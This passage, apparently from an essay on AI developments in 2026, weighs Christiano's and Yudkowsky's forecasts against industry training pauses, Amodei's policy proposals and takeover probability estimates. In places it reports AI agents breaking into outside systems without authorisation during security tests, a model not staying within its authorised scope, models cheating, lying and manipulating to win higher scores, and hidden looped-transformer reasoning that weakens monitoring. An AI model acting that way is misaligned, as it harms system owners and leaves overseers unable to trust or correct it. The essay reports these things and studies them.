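Astra's design added to the concern because it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning before producing any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

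Teams of AI agents may be less trustworthy than single agents. Anthropic found that teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions. Yet OpenAI's Superalignment plan depended on running its automated researcher on a vast scale, and Chen and colleagues' agents did better when they could read each other's results. In the summer of 2026, agents at leading companies broke into outside computer systems without authorisation during security tests.

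### Did the world become alarmed in time?

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and where "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that people would freak out the way they had about Covid. In his account, institutions had kept to their leisurely pace during the pandemic, and the measures a seriously alarmed person would take at once were "not even on the table for discussion when politicians meet".

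The events of 2026 test both statements. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its September post "Path to Astra", it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

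On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December Amodei had published a second part with proposals for legislation, and OpenAI was letting in some form of embedded evaluators, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.

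So Christiano was right that some of the people closest to AI would be alarmed enough beforehand to stop profitable work. Some politicians were also alarmed. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, dated 23 September. The bill doesn't fit Yudkowsky's remark about what politicians won't even discuss, if one applies that remark to AI.

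It fits the actual response better. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, and the accord he signed with six companies that week was voluntary. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The pauses were also short. At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points on Epoch's index. By 19 November, less than eight weeks after its second pause, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. Anthropic went ahead with the sale even though it had warned in its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #193*.

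### Verdicts at the end of 2026

In a November debate, Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil about 20%, that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They also disagreed about how much one can infer from present AIs mostly seeming nice. Shah and Yudkowsky had argued about nearly the same thing in November 2021, when Shah asked why good behaviour in safe situations would not carry over to unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models are encouraging on this point, but a model 4.7 times as large is still one that people can easily test and correct.

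Yudkowsky and Soares allowed in their 2025 book that weaker AIs might help with parts of the work, but not all of it. The successes of 2026 were all of that limited kind, so they contradict neither the book nor what Yudkowsky told Shah in 2021, when he expected people to try clever training methods that would fail to prevent catastrophe. The agents found training methods that make a model much less deceptive and still work on a larger one, but nobody has shown that such methods would be enough for a superintelligence.

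Christiano had become much more pessimistic. He was still running the Alignment Research Center and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he saw a one in three chance that within a year AI would be powerful enough to overthrow a government, if nobody slowed down. He thought that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope was that AIs would find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

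Christiano's plan is still the one he defended in 2022, but he is far less confident that it will work. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast as they can.

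Several approaches could together have a good chance of success even if each one is more likely to fail than to work. If three independent approaches each have a 40% chance of working, there is a 78% chance that at least one works. But if they all depend on people recognising a good answer, they may all fail together, and the chance could be little better than 40%.

Christiano also said that risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He wanted companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he thought, China could steal them during an intelligence explosion, and the companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.
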